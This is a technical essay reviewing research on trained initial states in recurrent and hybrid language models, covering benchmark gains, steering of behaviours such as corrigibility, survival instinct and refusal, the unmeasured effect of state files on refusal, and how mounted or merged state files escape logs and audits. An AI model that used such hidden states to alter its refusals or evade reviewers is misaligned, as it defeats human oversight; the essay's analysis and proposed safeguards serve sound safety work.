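Here is a two-dimensional example. Suppose that the output embedding of "tea" is (1, 0) and that of "coffee" is (0, 1). The initial state is

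S₀ = [2 0; 0 0]

or 2vwᵀ with v = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0). The gate is 0.99, the prompt has 100 tokens, and without the initial state the model gives "tea" a logit of 1.0 and "coffee" 1.5.

- If the query is (1, 0), the logit of "tea" rises by 2 × 0.37 × 1 × 1, or about 0.73. "Tea" is now ahead of "coffee", 1.73 to 1.5.
- If the query is (0.6, 0.8), the match is only partial and the rise is 0.44. "Coffee" stays ahead, 1.5 to 1.44.
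- If the query is (0, 1), nothing changes.
- If the query is (1, 0) but the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the rise is less than 0.0001.

Young tested the formula at one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 50 learned directions at four strengths, with 500 prompts for each combination. The median R² was 0.98, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Young writes in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix he fits G to the measured changes, because G also has to account for what later layers do to the signal. The high R² therefore supports the formula's general form more than the idea that one can predict a logit from the gates.

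The fit was also much worse elsewhere, with R² dropping to about 0.05 for the 50th most likely token and slightly below zero at the heads Young tried in Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2. When Young used the formula to choose directions that should raise a particular token's logit, the logit rose in 85% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16. The formula is useful for seeing what an effect depends on, but not for calculating what a given state file will do.

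### The 0.03% result and the first character

In the S₀ tuning experiments, Young measured how long a trained initial state affects Qwen3.5-4B. Young ran the model on the same prompt tokens from the trained state and from a state of zeros, then compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The difference, measured as a ratio based on the KL divergence, fell over the course of the prompt and reached 0.03% at the last token.

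Young describes this as the decay of the state's direct influence. But the comparison used the whole model's outputs, so it should also include any influence that later layers had picked up from the initial state and carried forward. If so, both the direct and indirect effects on the output had nearly vanished, at least at that position.

Of the model's 27 corrected programming answers, 23 differ from the failed ones at the first character. In the other four, the first difference comes at characters 16, 28, 32 and 36. Young concludes that the initial state biases the model just enough to change the first token, and that the rest of the answer then develops differently.

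These two findings are hard to reconcile. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the probabilities at the last position of the prompt, where Young found almost no difference. In these runs it always chose the most likely token, so a tiny difference could change the choice only if the top two tokens were nearly tied.

Young does not say what the KL divergence is divided by, so estimating how close the top two tokens must be in probability to switch order requires an assumption. If it is divided by the divergence at the start of the prompt, and that was 1 in natural-log units, the divergence at the end would be 0.0003. By a standard inequality, the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, would then be at most 1.2 percentage points. The gap between the top two tokens could change by at most twice that, or 2.4 points. Tokens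 with probabilities of 40% and 39% could switch order, but tokens with 60% and 30% could not. If the divergence at the start had been 10, the gap could change by at most 7.7 points.

The 23 pairs of tokens may have been related, since it seems unlikely that so many unrelated pairs were all this close. Answers to programming problems tend to begin in one of a few ways, such as with code or with a sentence of explanation. If the model gave two of these openings nearly equal probability, a small shift toward one of them could have changed the opening of many answers. Young reports where the answers diverge but not which tokens changed, so this is a guess.

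Near-ties may not explain everything. During training, the early tokens of each example solution can influence the initial state most, so training should have noticeably changed the first token's probability unless the model already predicted that token correctly.

The other comes from a separate test in which Young sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. The trained state still raised the share of correct answers by 28 points. Near-ties have no special importance under random sampling. If the probabilities for the first token differ by 1.2 points in total variation, matched runs need to differ in their first token only about once in 80 answers, which could account for about 1 point of the improvement. Either the difference at the first token was much larger than we would expect from the 0.03% figure, or the initial state also affected later tokens.

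A ratio can be small because its denominator is large, and an average over many prompts could hide large differences on a few. The initial state could also have more effect later in the answer than at the end of the prompt, even though it keeps fading, because the queries are different. Training stored in the state whatever helped the model write solutions, so the queries that best match the stored information may occur while the model is writing code.

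The analysis of first characters also covers only the problems that went from wrong to right. Without the same count for the other problems, we can't tell whether early differences are particular to corrected answers or whether the trained state changes the opening of almost every answer. Publishing the probabilities of the top few first tokens, with and without the trained state, would resolve most of this uncertainty. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) similarly uses total variation to measure how much earlier text affects a recurrent model's predictions. Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids the problem of an unknown denominator.

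### How early changes last

Once two runs have chosen different tokens, they differ in their text as well as their initial state, because the model continues from each token it generates. Suppose an initial state raises the probability of "Bonjour" just enough to make it the first word of a reply. French is the natural way to continue after a French greeting, so the rest of the reply might be in French even if the initial state disappeared at this point.

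Researchers could separate this effect from a lasting influence of the state by starting the unmodified model from an initial state of all zeros, giving it the first token of each answer it produced from the trained state, and letting it write the rest. If it solved most of the 27 problems, the trained state would have mattered mainly for the first token. If it still failed, the state must have helped with later tokens too.

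An initial state can also have a lasting effect when the text stays the same. When the first token of the prompt arrives, the initial state has passed through only one gate, so its effect on the layer's output is near its strongest. Later layers compute their gates, keys and values from that altered output and write altered information into their own states. This information can outlast the initial state in the layer where the change began. Young found some support for this in a single run on Qwen3.5-4B. Training the initial states of only the first eight recurrent layers, which have more layers after them to influence, worked as well as training all 24, whereas training only the last eight gave a little over half the improvement.

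In a hybrid model, the attention layers can preserve such changes for even longer, because entries in the KV cache do not decay under ordinary attention. In Qwen3.5, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, so the initial state affects the cache entries for the first few tokens when it has barely decayed. The model can still attend to those entries thousands of tokens later.

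A recurrent state can also change what the attention layers retrieve from the prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. They then replaced the output of a block of three recurrent layers at the last position of the prompt with the output from a run in which the model was answering a different question. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered that other question, although the text of the prompt had not changed. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer. The recurrent layers had built the query that the attention layer used to retrieve the value.

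An initial state could therefore affect which exact facts the model outputs, even facts the state does not contain, by changing which part of the prompt an attention layer retrieves. Zeng and colleagues used states that the model had computed from real questions just before the answer, so it is not yet known whether a trained initial state could do this after fading over a long prompt.

Recurrent layers may sometimes supply the fact as well. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after a hybrid model's last attention layer moved the answer towards that fact. This qualifies the 0% that Afendulev and colleagues measured for dictionary lookup from the state alone. In their test, the attention layers had also lost the context, and a late recurrent layer may need the attention layers to determine what to look up. With a loaded state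 file, the attention layers can still read the whole prompt, so a fact in a late layer's initial state might be easier to retrieve than the 0% suggests, if the gates preserve it.

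## What trained states have been shown to change

The strongest evidence of what a trained initial state can change comes from short programming problems. There are also results for maths, database queries and general language tasks. Most of the evidence on style and disposition is examples rather than measurements.

### Programming problems

Young trained initial states on solutions each model had written for the first 80 HumanEval problems, then tested the models on the other 84. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no random sampling. The table shows average scores and standard deviations across training runs, with ten runs per method on Qwen3.5-4B and three on Falcon-H1-7B.

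| Method | Numbers trained (Qwen / Falcon) | Qwen3.5-4B | Falcon-H1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| LoRA | 4.7 million / 22.2 million | 61.5% ± 5.1 | 71.4% ± 2.4 |
| S₀ tuning | 12.6 million / 34.6 million | 72.2% ± 1.7 | 71.8% ± 1.3 |
| State-offset tuning | 12.6 million / not tested | 74.8% ± 3.6 | not tested |

Qwen solved about 20 more problems when it started from the trained state than when it started from zeros, and about 9 more than with a LoRA adapter. State tuning also seems to cause fewer failures on problems the model could already solve. In one run it fixed 23 failures and introduced 4, while the LoRA runs introduced 6.7 on average and 14 in the worst case.

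Young gives a p-value below 0.001 for the lead over LoRA. This accounts for randomness in training but not for the choice of problems, because every run used the same 84. For the run that fixed 23 problems and broke 4, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 6 percentage points, much smaller than the improvement over the untrained model. The lead over LoRA is less certain and could be a good deal smaller or larger on other problems.

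State tuning trained more than twice as many parameters on Qwen as LoRA did, so Young also tried larger adapters. An adapter with 9.4 million parameters gained only 2.1 points on average, and one of its ten runs scored only 4.8%. With 12.6 million parameters, the same size as the state, the average score fell by 15.5 points, and eight of the ten runs scored worse than the untrained model. Young attributes this to overfitting, with the large adapter learning the peculiarities of the few training examples. These results make it unlikely that state tuning outperformed LoRA simply because it trained more parameters. But Young kept the learning rate and number of steps that had worked for the small adapter. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have prevented the drop, so the 15.5-point loss is a poor estimate of how a well-tuned adapter of that size would perform.

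Which layers the adapter changes may matter more than its size. On Qwen, it changed only the eight attention layers, not the 24 recurrent layers. On Falcon-H1, it changed both attention and recurrent components, and the two methods tied. Two models are too few to establish the reason. Young does not report results for an adapter on Qwen's recurrent layers, which would have been a stronger competitor.

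The Falcon result also depended on the scale factor. With 0.07, the value that suited Qwen, Falcon gained only 8.3 points. With 0.65 it gained 31, and with 2.0 it did worse than without training. Young describes no separate set of problems for choosing this factor and probably chose it on the test problems, which would slightly inflate Falcon's score.

As a control, Young applied prefix tuning to Qwen2.5-3B, which uses only attention. The score fell in all nine runs, by 13.9 points on average. Young takes this as a sign that recurrence matters to the method's success. The evidence is weak because both the model and the training method differ from those in the main experiment. Prefix tuning on the attention layers of Qwen3.5-4B itself would have isolated the cause better.

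### Maths and database queries

Gains outside programming were much smaller. Scores rose by 4.8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 2.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Both gains were statistically significant, over eight runs for MATH-500 and ten for GSM8K. Young calls these gains transfer, which implies that the state came from the programming solutions and that the training examples contained no maths.

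The trained state did not change the score on Spider, a benchmark for writing SQL database queries, at any of five scale factors. Young suggests that SQL queries all begin in much the same way, so a state that mainly affects the opening of an answer can change little. A simpler possibility is that a state trained on Python functions contains nothing useful for SQL. Young ran this test only once and does not present it as a formal result.

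### Did the state mostly change the form of the answer?

Qwen3.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, a feature called thinking. Young switched thinking off in every test. This matters for interpreting the results, as the scores for four sizes of Qwen3.5 show:

| Model | Numbers in the state | From zeros | From a trained state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.7 million | 14.3% | 16.9% |
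| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.7 million | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6 million | 48.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 million | 32.1% | 76.1% |

Without training, the 9B model did worse than the 4B model. Young attributes this to having thinking switched off, which hurt the larger model more. The 9B model's 44-point gain after training probably came mostly from recovering ability that the test conditions had suppressed, since 20 training steps on a few dozen of its own solutions are unlikely to have taught it that much programming. Young does not report scores with thinking switched on, which would show how much of the suppressed ability the trained state recovered.

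The size of the state does not explain the pattern either. The two smaller models have states of the same size, yet one gained 19 points and the other less than 3, which was not statistically significant. The two larger models also have states of the same size, and they gained about 24 and 44 points. The models in each pair differ in their weights, so we would expect their gains to differ if the state brings out abilities that the weights already provide.

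Training on ten solutions produced an average gain of 25.4 points, although the runs varied widely. With either 25 or 50 solutions, the gain was 22.6 points. This also suggests that the state isn't storing programming techniques, since more examples should then have helped. Ten examples could convey a habit that all the solutions share, such as starting with code straight away. Such a habit would also fit the finding that most corrected answers differ from the failed ones at the first character.

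HumanEval gives the model the beginning of a function and runs whatever it returns, so a correct solution can still fail if the model surrounds the code with explanation that the test program does not strip out. Young does not report how many of the untrained model's failures had this cause.

The results also lack a comparison with a better written prompt. An instruction such as "reply with the finished function and nothing else" uses a dozen tokens, and a few worked examples would use several hundred. Until someone runs these baselines, it is unclear how much of the improvement a prompt could achieve without the 50 MB file.

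### Mamba models trained on thousands of examples

Earlier experiments on Mamba were less favourable to state tuning. Kang and colleagues trained on Spider itself, with 6,918 examples, and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Their LoRA adapter changed only the weights in the recurrent part of each layer.

| Method | Spider, Mamba 1.4B | Spider, Mamba-2 1.3B | GLUE, Mamba 130M |
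|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 39.7 | 47.4 | 68.6 |
| Initial-state tuning | 51.8 | 54.3 | 77.4 |
| LoRA on the recurrent part | 56.3 | 45.4 | 78.3 |
| State-offset tuning | 57.4 | 58.5 | 78.5 |
| Training all weights | 66.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |

On Mamba, initial-state tuning clearly beat prefix tuning but trailed LoRA. Kang and colleagues report scores from single runs, using whichever of up to ten rounds of training did best on the validation set, so differences of a point or two mean little.

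Most of the shortfall on Spider came from difficult queries. The model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 77.8% on easy queries with a trained state and 75.0% with LoRA, but on hard queries it scored 35.1% with a trained state and 50.6% with LoRA. Hard queries tend to be longer, so the fading of the initial state could explain the gap. State-offset tuning, whose effect does not fade, scored 44.8% on them. The pattern was weaker in a model twice the size, where LoRA led by 5.7 points on hard queries but was slightly behind on the hardest category.

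Adapters can do better still when they change other weights. Galim and colleagues applied LoRA to a matrix outside the recurrent part of Mamba 1.4B and reached 61.8% on Spider, ten points more than initial-state tuning. On GLUE, LoRA on such matrices averaged 80.5, compared with 76.8 for initial-state tuning. Prefix tuning averaged much less, 68.6, mainly because it scored 35.6% on one task where guessing would score about a third.

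State tuning beat LoRA on Qwen3.5 but lost to it on Mamba. Young's hypothesis that the method needs the larger capacity of matrix states, which Mamba lacks, may explain the difference. Initial-state tuning also beat LoRA by 8.9 points in the Mamba-2 column, which seems to support the hypothesis, but the LoRA score there is unusually low. Galim and colleagues also tested LoRA on the recurrent part of Mamba-2 1.3B. It scored 54.1% on Spider with half as many trained parameters, practically the same as the 54.3% for initial-state tuning. LoRA applied throughout the model reached 64.5%.

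Another Mamba-2 result goes against the explanation. Kang and colleagues tested a small Mamba-2 on DART, a benchmark for turning structured data into sentences, using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Initial-state tuning scored 37.2, prefix tuning 46.5 and LoRA 49.6. Initial-state tuning had scored 46.2 on the original Mamba of the same size, so it did worse with Mamba-2's larger state. It also scored below prefix tuning, even though an initial state can in principle do anything in a recurrent layer that a prefix can. The difficulty was therefore probably in training the state, not in how much it could hold.

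The difference in training data alone could explain the reversal. Young used about 48 examples, few enough for an adapter to overfit, whereas Spider provides thousands, so an adapter's greater flexibility could help. Training both methods on one hybrid model with 50, 500 and 5,000 examples would test this directly.

The Mamba results show that a trained state can improve SQL generation when the training examples are SQL, so Young's zero on Spider is weak evidence about structured output in general.

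### The RWKV-7 scores

For RWKV-7, Liu and colleagues list the following scores before and after standard state tuning:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Before × 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 78.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 53.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The reported scores all improve by exactly 10% after state tuning, which would not happen with real measurements. Liu and colleagues write that state tuning "meets its 10% target", and they add in a footnote to the results that the benchmark is still in progress and that "only the baseline results are considered valid". The scores after tuning therefore appear to be targets. The footnote also applies to the paper's three more elaborate methods, whose scores are similarly close to fixed multiples of the baseline. None of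 these numbers is evidence that state tuning improves RWKV-7.

### Style, voice and music

RWKV's tutorial demonstrates state tuning with training examples full of emojis, and the resulting state makes the model use emojis. The tutorial also says that state tuning "can even be used for alignment because of its strong transferability". Alignment here would mean shaping how a model behaves towards users, such as what it agrees to do. The tutorial gives no measurements to support the alignment claim, and the emoji example is poor evidence for it because a model can change its tone without changing what it agrees to answer.

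Outside text, the speech synthesiser Lina-Speech stores a person's voice in an initial state. A voice suits this method because it should stay the same whatever the words are. As Young points out, the work on Lina-Speech did not compare the method with LoRA, so it does not show whether storing a voice in a state works better than storing it in a small change to the weights.

With MIDI-RWKV, a model that fills gaps in music, state tuning gave less consistent results than LoRA. Young found the opposite on Qwen3.5, where LoRA's results varied three times as much as state tuning's. Consistency seems to depend on the task and training recipe, so we should not expect state tuning to be consistent in general.

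State Soup used no gradient training. According to Young, it found that the states of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model cluster by task after the model reads worked examples, so two prompts that illustrate the same task leave similar states even if their examples differ. This would help explain why blending such states can improve performance, because an average within a cluster still represents the task while the details of individual examples partly cancel out. It also suggests that a recurrent state naturally represents the task, and that gradient descent may only need to find that representation.

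### Steering a state without training

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, introduced state steering, which needs only pairs of contrasting examples. For each layer they computed

Δs = average state with the behaviour − average state without it

and then added a multiple of Δs to the model's state. A positive multiple should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one should weaken it.

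The researchers tested seven behaviours in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV-5 model with 7 billion: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes to oneself), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each question offered two answers, A and B. In one corrigibility question, the developers tell the model they would like it to use more slang and ask if it consents. The researchers measured how much steering changed the probability of the answer showing the behaviour.

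Paulo and colleagues also tested activation steering, which adds a similar difference to the vectors passing between layers instead of to the state. The effects on Mamba were modest. The largest was a change of 0.15 in the probability of a survival-instinct answer, and several behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, hardly changed. These figures overstate the effect at a typical layer, because they are the strongest found at any layer. An attention-based model of similar size responded somewhat more than Mamba on many of the behaviours, but its sycophancy also hardly changed. Among the larger models, steering changed refusal and sycophancy less in RWKV-5 than in the attention-based Llama 2. Recurrent models may therefore be harder to steer in this way, at least on these two behaviours.

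State steering also worked on both models, but Paulo and colleagues show its effects only in a chart and do not discuss refusal or sycophancy separately. Combining activation steering and state steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that activation steering already changes the state, so state steering adds less.

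The effects on free text were more striking. The researchers asked RWKV-5 for a story about dogs and, just before the reply, added half the difference between the states left by "Use French" and "Write in English". This single addition made the model write the story in French. Other differences produced very formal language, a hostile narrator or the style of a text message. Too much steering spoiled the answer. The text-message version of the story was only "U ok?" at double strength.

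These are selected examples without success rates, but the French one is consistent with the experiments in which Qwen3.5-4B kept answering in the requested language when only its recurrent state remained. It also resembles the use of a state file, because the change happened once and the rest of the reply followed from it. Someone could save a steered state and load it before a new prompt, but its effect would then have to last through the whole prompt instead of acting immediately before the answer.

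More recent work controls individual words. In *WriteSAE*, Young wrote a chosen direction into the state of a small Qwen3.5 model at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own updates. The target tokens ranked between 100th and 1,000th in the unmodified model's predictions. They appeared in 33.3% of continuations without the edit and in all of them with it. Young describes this as the first steering through the stored state of a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had steered whole states two years earlier. Young's edits were new in their precision. They did not work on Mamba-2, and they require someone to intervene during generation, which is not possible with a state file alone.

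Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve performance rather than change behaviour. They looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through a bottleneck, and multiplied most of the activations there by two or five. Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without training for any particular task. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, Mamba improved from 84% to 92%. This intervention leaves the initial state at zero and acts throughout the text, so it does not show what a state file can do, but it is another case of a recurrent model performing better without acquiring new information.

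### Refusal before and after state tuning

None of the main published studies of state tuning measured refusal, though a measurement may exist elsewhere. Young tested programming, maths and SQL. Kang and colleagues and Galim and colleagues tested SQL, summaries, data descriptions and language understanding, and Galim and colleagues also tested image classification. RWKV gives no figures for alignment.

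The work on state steering does not fill this gap. It tested whether models choose answer A or B on questions about refusal, not whether they refuse real requests. It also steered with the difference between average states, which may be much weaker than a state optimised by gradient descent for thousands of steps. Kang and colleagues warn that their method could let people adapt a model to harmful or biased data with few resources, but they did not test this.

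In a basic experiment, a researcher would give a chat model the same harmful and harmless requests, starting from a zero state and from several trained states, and count how many of each kind of request the model refuses. The experiment should include states trained for ordinary purposes, such as writing code or using emojis, because users are most likely to load those. It would also have to include long conversations, where the initial state has had more time to fade.

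### Eliciting abilities and adding new ones

A trained state could make a model use an ability that it already has, or it could give the model a new one. One way to tell them apart is to allow several attempts. If training only makes a model more likely to give answers that it already gives sometimes, then its advantage should shrink as the untrained model gets more tries. Young measured this on Qwen3.5-4B with random sampling, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed:

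| Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| LoRA | 56.3% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| S₀ tuning | 70.3% | 84.5% | 88.5% |

LoRA's results fit the pattern of elicitation almost perfectly, since it helped on the first attempt but had lost its advantage after five. The state-tuned model solved as many problems in one attempt as the untrained model did in ten, and after ten attempts it was still 19 points (16 problems) ahead.

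A higher success rate over ten attempts may not reflect new ability, because a trained state could produce it by changing only the form of the answer. Suppose that, on some problem, the untrained model starts its answer in a usable form 2% of the time and solves the problem in 80% of those cases. Each attempt then has a 1.6% chance of success, and ten attempts have about a 15% chance of at least one success. If a trained state raises the share of usable openings to 95% while the model's programming ability stays the same, each attempt succeeds 76% of the time, and ten attempts almost always include a success.

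The LoRA scores don't fit this explanation well. LoRA trained on the same solutions and should have learned the same form, yet its score after ten attempts did not improve. It may have learned the form while damaging other abilities, which would be consistent with its failures on problems the model could solve before training. A more informative test would be to give the untrained model several hundred attempts at the 16 extra problems. If it eventually solved most of them, that would mean the trained state had made rare answers common.

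Other features of Young's experiments favour elicitation. The model wrote its own training solutions, so the only outside information was which of them passed the tests. It also improved at maths without training on maths examples. Young acknowledges that HumanEval problems may have been in Qwen's original training data, in which case some of the improvement could come from better recall of solutions the model had already seen.

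GLUE is harder to classify. One of its tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Galim and colleagues report that a small Mamba scored 32.3% on it before training, about what guessing would give, and 78.5% with a trained initial state. Training all the model's weights gave 80.8%, so training the state alone achieved nearly all of the same gain. The training set had hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than in the programming experiments. The untrained model may have failed only because it did not know which labels to use, but the same doubt applies to the gain from full training.

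None of these experiments shows a trained state supplying facts that the weights lack. The closest evidence is discouraging for hybrid models, because Qwen3.5-4B could not look up a single dictionary entry when only its recurrent state remained. But that state came from reading text, and gradient descent might find a better one. Researchers could test this by training a state on invented facts and then asking about them in different wording.

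Changing how often a model refuses would not require teaching it new facts or skills. A model that declines a request can often carry it out, and it already produces both refusals and compliant answers in other contexts. The change is closer to switching from English to French than to learning a dictionary. The missing measurements of refusal are therefore more important than the modest results from steering would suggest.

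## How state files are shared and loaded

One person trains a state file, another may convert it to a different format, and a third may load it into a model that other people use. The RWKV project documents most of these steps and points out in its tutorial that other users can benefit from loading a state you trained.

### What people publish

State tuning is one of several methods in Joluck's *RWKV-PEFT*, the training program described earlier. When a run ends, the program leaves a .pth file with the trained state and a text file with the training log. The person who ran the training also has the examples and settings, which together best show what the state should do. But the state works without the log, examples or settings, so that person can publish it alone.

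Eight public collections on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, contain at least 42 state files. This count is based mostly on file lists from around the end of 2024 and early 2025. The largest collection, shoumenchougou's *RWKV-6-State-for-st*, has 22 files for tasks such as answering questions, writing doggerel and expanding passages of fiction. Each file has a one-line note naming its base model, and one 1.47-kilobyte README covers the whole collection. The next largest, cgisky's *ai00_rwkv_x060*, has ten states and a 74-byte README, too short for more than a sentence. BlinkDL offers five states.

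The smaller collections also vary in how much they explain. *RWKV States* has two short sentences, and only the second names the training dataset. The README for yueyulin's *rwkv6_7b_statestuning* is 9 kilobytes long, and Seikaijyu's *RWKV6-7B-v2.1-DCoT.state* links to a dataset.

*RWKV World 7B 2.1 State PengBo Style* has one of the clearer descriptions of training data. The state imitates Bo Peng, the founder of RWKV. Its maker trained it on Peng's posts since April 2022 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, plus a small amount of general conversation. In the sample chat, a user asks whether RWKV-7 will be stronger than Mamba. The model replies that a friend has tested the two and that "the table below" shows RWKV-7 winning, but there is no table. Without an answer from the unmodified model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this came from the state. Still, a state trained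 to copy someone's style may also pick up their opinions, which a user who wanted only the style might not expect.

Some of the 42 files are probably copies. Five of shoumenchougou's states match BlinkDL's five in base model, tasks and training lengths, which suggests that shoumenchougou converted BlinkDL's for another program. Anyone who downloads a converted state has to trust both the trainer and the person who converted it, unless they can compare its numbers with the original.

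The size of a state file gives no clue to what it does. RWKV-6 7B has 32 layers with 64 matrices of 64 × 64 numbers each:

32 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 8,388,608 numbers

At two bytes per number, this comes to 16.8 MB. Every listed state for that model is this size, whether it makes the model write doggerel or answer questions in English.

### Opening the file

A .pth file is the usual way to save a model in PyTorch, the library that RWKV's training program uses. It normally relies on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle contains steps for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls, so a malicious pickle can run code on the user's computer as soon as a program loads it, before the model reads any text.

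Hugging Face scans pickle files and lists their imports, the existing pieces of code that each file uses. It lists three imports for each of BlinkDL's five states, all ordinary parts of saving arrays of numbers, and marks the files "Safe". README files get the same label, so it is not evidence that a model will behave well after loading a state.

Whether code in a pickle runs also depends on the program that opens the file. RWKV's sample chat program uses PyTorch's standard loading function, and the instructions allow PyTorch versions as old as 1.13. Before version 2.6, released in early 2025, this function ran any code the pickle called by default. Newer versions default to a restricted mode that accepts only the kinds of objects models normally need.

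Even this mode had a serious flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a malicious .pth file could corrupt memory and potentially run code despite the restrictions. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. According to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 30 January 2026. That was only three days after the flaw became public, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

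The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes. RWKV's tools currently use both formats. State tuning still produces .pth files, and the 2026 base models that BlinkDL published in *rwkv7-g1* are also pickles. The Ai00 server accepts only safetensors models and requires states to have the extension .state. These states appear to be safetensors files with a different extension, since *ai00_core*, the documentation for Ai00's core library, lists safetensors as a dependency and Hugging Face shows no pickle imports for the states.

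Anyone who wants to use a newly trained state in Ai00 therefore has to convert it first. This requires opening the .pth file, so whoever converts it still risks running malicious code, but later users of the converted file do not.

A state file in safetensors format can be harmless to the computer that opens it and still make the model behave badly. Converting a .pth state to safetensors without rounding keeps the numbers exactly the same, so the state changes the model's answers in the same way as before.

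### Mounting a state

The RWKV project recommends mounting the state, which means that a program such as Ai00 or RWKV Runner loads the state and the base model as separate files. The base model must be the one the state was trained on. RWKV-6 7B version 2.1 and version 3 have states of the same size, so a program that checked only the shape of the arrays would accept a state made for the wrong version, and the model might then behave in ways the trainer never saw.

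shoumenchougou's *RWKV-7-G1-RolePlay-State* (2025) shows what this means for upkeep. On 14 October 2025, shoumenchougou retrained the role-play state for a new base model without changing the training data. Two weeks later, another base model arrived and shoumenchougou trained the state again, this time with a lot of new data.

In Ai00, the configuration entry for a state can include a name and an identifier as well as the file's path. RWKV advises operators to leave the identifier unset in normal use. If it is unset, the server assigns a random one. Users of the web interface can choose one mounted state at a time from a menu. Other software chooses a state by including its identifier in a request.

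Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant this way and asks someone to review a strange reply. What the reviewer can find out depends on which records the company kept:

- The conversation contains the customer's messages, any system prompt and the model's replies, but nothing from the state.
- The full request may contain the state's identifier. If the server assigned it at random, the reviewer also needs a record that links it to a file.
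- The server's response contains the path to the base model and the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply. RWKV's examples have no field for the state, which adds no tokens to the count either.
- The list of loaded models contains only the base model in RWKV's example.
- The configuration file contains the path to the state, unless an administrator loaded it later through a separate command.
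- The state file contains millions of numbers and no readable instructions.

An administrator can also make a state take effect as soon as it is loaded. Requests then presumably need no identifier, so the reviewer would have to rely on the server's records. Because *ai00_core* already treats states as components separate from LoRA adapters, the developers could probably easily include the state's name and a checksum in every response. The checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would also show whether someone had replaced the file with another of the same name.

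The role-play state shows why it matters which version was active. Users pair it with an ordinary system prompt that describes a character. In November 2025, shoumenchougou released a version that produces shorter replies. If an operator installed it and kept the same system prompt, the logs would show shorter replies with no change in the prompt to explain them.

A state can also affect outputs other than text. Ai00 accepts a state when it ranks a list of possible answers or computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If a company used those embeddings to search its documents, a state might change which documents employees find, without producing an odd reply that someone could notice.

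Ai00's sample configuration also allows connections from other computers and skips authentication for administrative commands, including the one that loads a state. With these settings, anyone who can connect to the server could switch to another state in the model folder. Operators should turn on authentication and replace the sample password, which appears in RWKV's documentation.

RWKV's simpler sample program shows even less on-screen evidence of a loaded state. It prints the model's name but not the state's. It shows its opening greeting only when no state is loaded, so a user who knows the program well might notice that the greeting is missing.

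RWKV advises chatbot developers to "always check the text corresponding to the state" and keep a record of that text. This works for a state the model computed by reading a conversation, but a trained state has no corresponding text. The closest equivalent would be a record of its training data and settings.

### Merging a state into the model

Instead of mounting a state, a user can run a script that combines it with the base model into a single model file. For programs that cannot load a separate state, shoumenchougou recommends this method.

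Merging the state into the model removes most of the evidence described above. The configuration no longer needs an entry for the state, requests need no identifier, and the model folder contains one file instead of two. A reviewer who asks for a list of every loaded component would see only the model, and the list would be complete and correct. The state would also be hard to notice from the file size, since adding 16.8 MB to the 15.3 GB 7B model in cgisky's collection would make it about 0.1% larger.

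The reviewer could compare the merged file's checksum with that of the official release. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, but not how, and a file can change for many ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning or conversion to another format. If the file came from an unknown publisher, the reviewer might not know which official release to compare it with.

In a separate RWKV state file, the arrays have names such as "blocks.0.att.time_state". If the merging script keeps these names, the state would stand out in a list of the merged model's arrays, although few users would ever look at one. Merging a LoRA adapter adds no names to this list, because it only changes the numbers in existing weight matrices. A merged state may therefore be easier to find than a merged adapter, if the reviewer knows to look for it.

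### State files compared with prompts and adapters

The sizes below assume four bytes per number. The figures for the adapter and the state file come from Young's experiments on Qwen3.5-4B, and the soft prompt is an example with 20 vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

| | System prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA adapter | State file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable as text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Size | Usually a few kilobytes | 0.2 MB | 19 MB | 50 MB |
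| Tied to one model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible in the prompt log | Yes, if the log includes system prompts | No | No | No |
| Cost to make | Time to write it | A training run | About 5 minutes on one A10G | About 3 minutes on one A10G |

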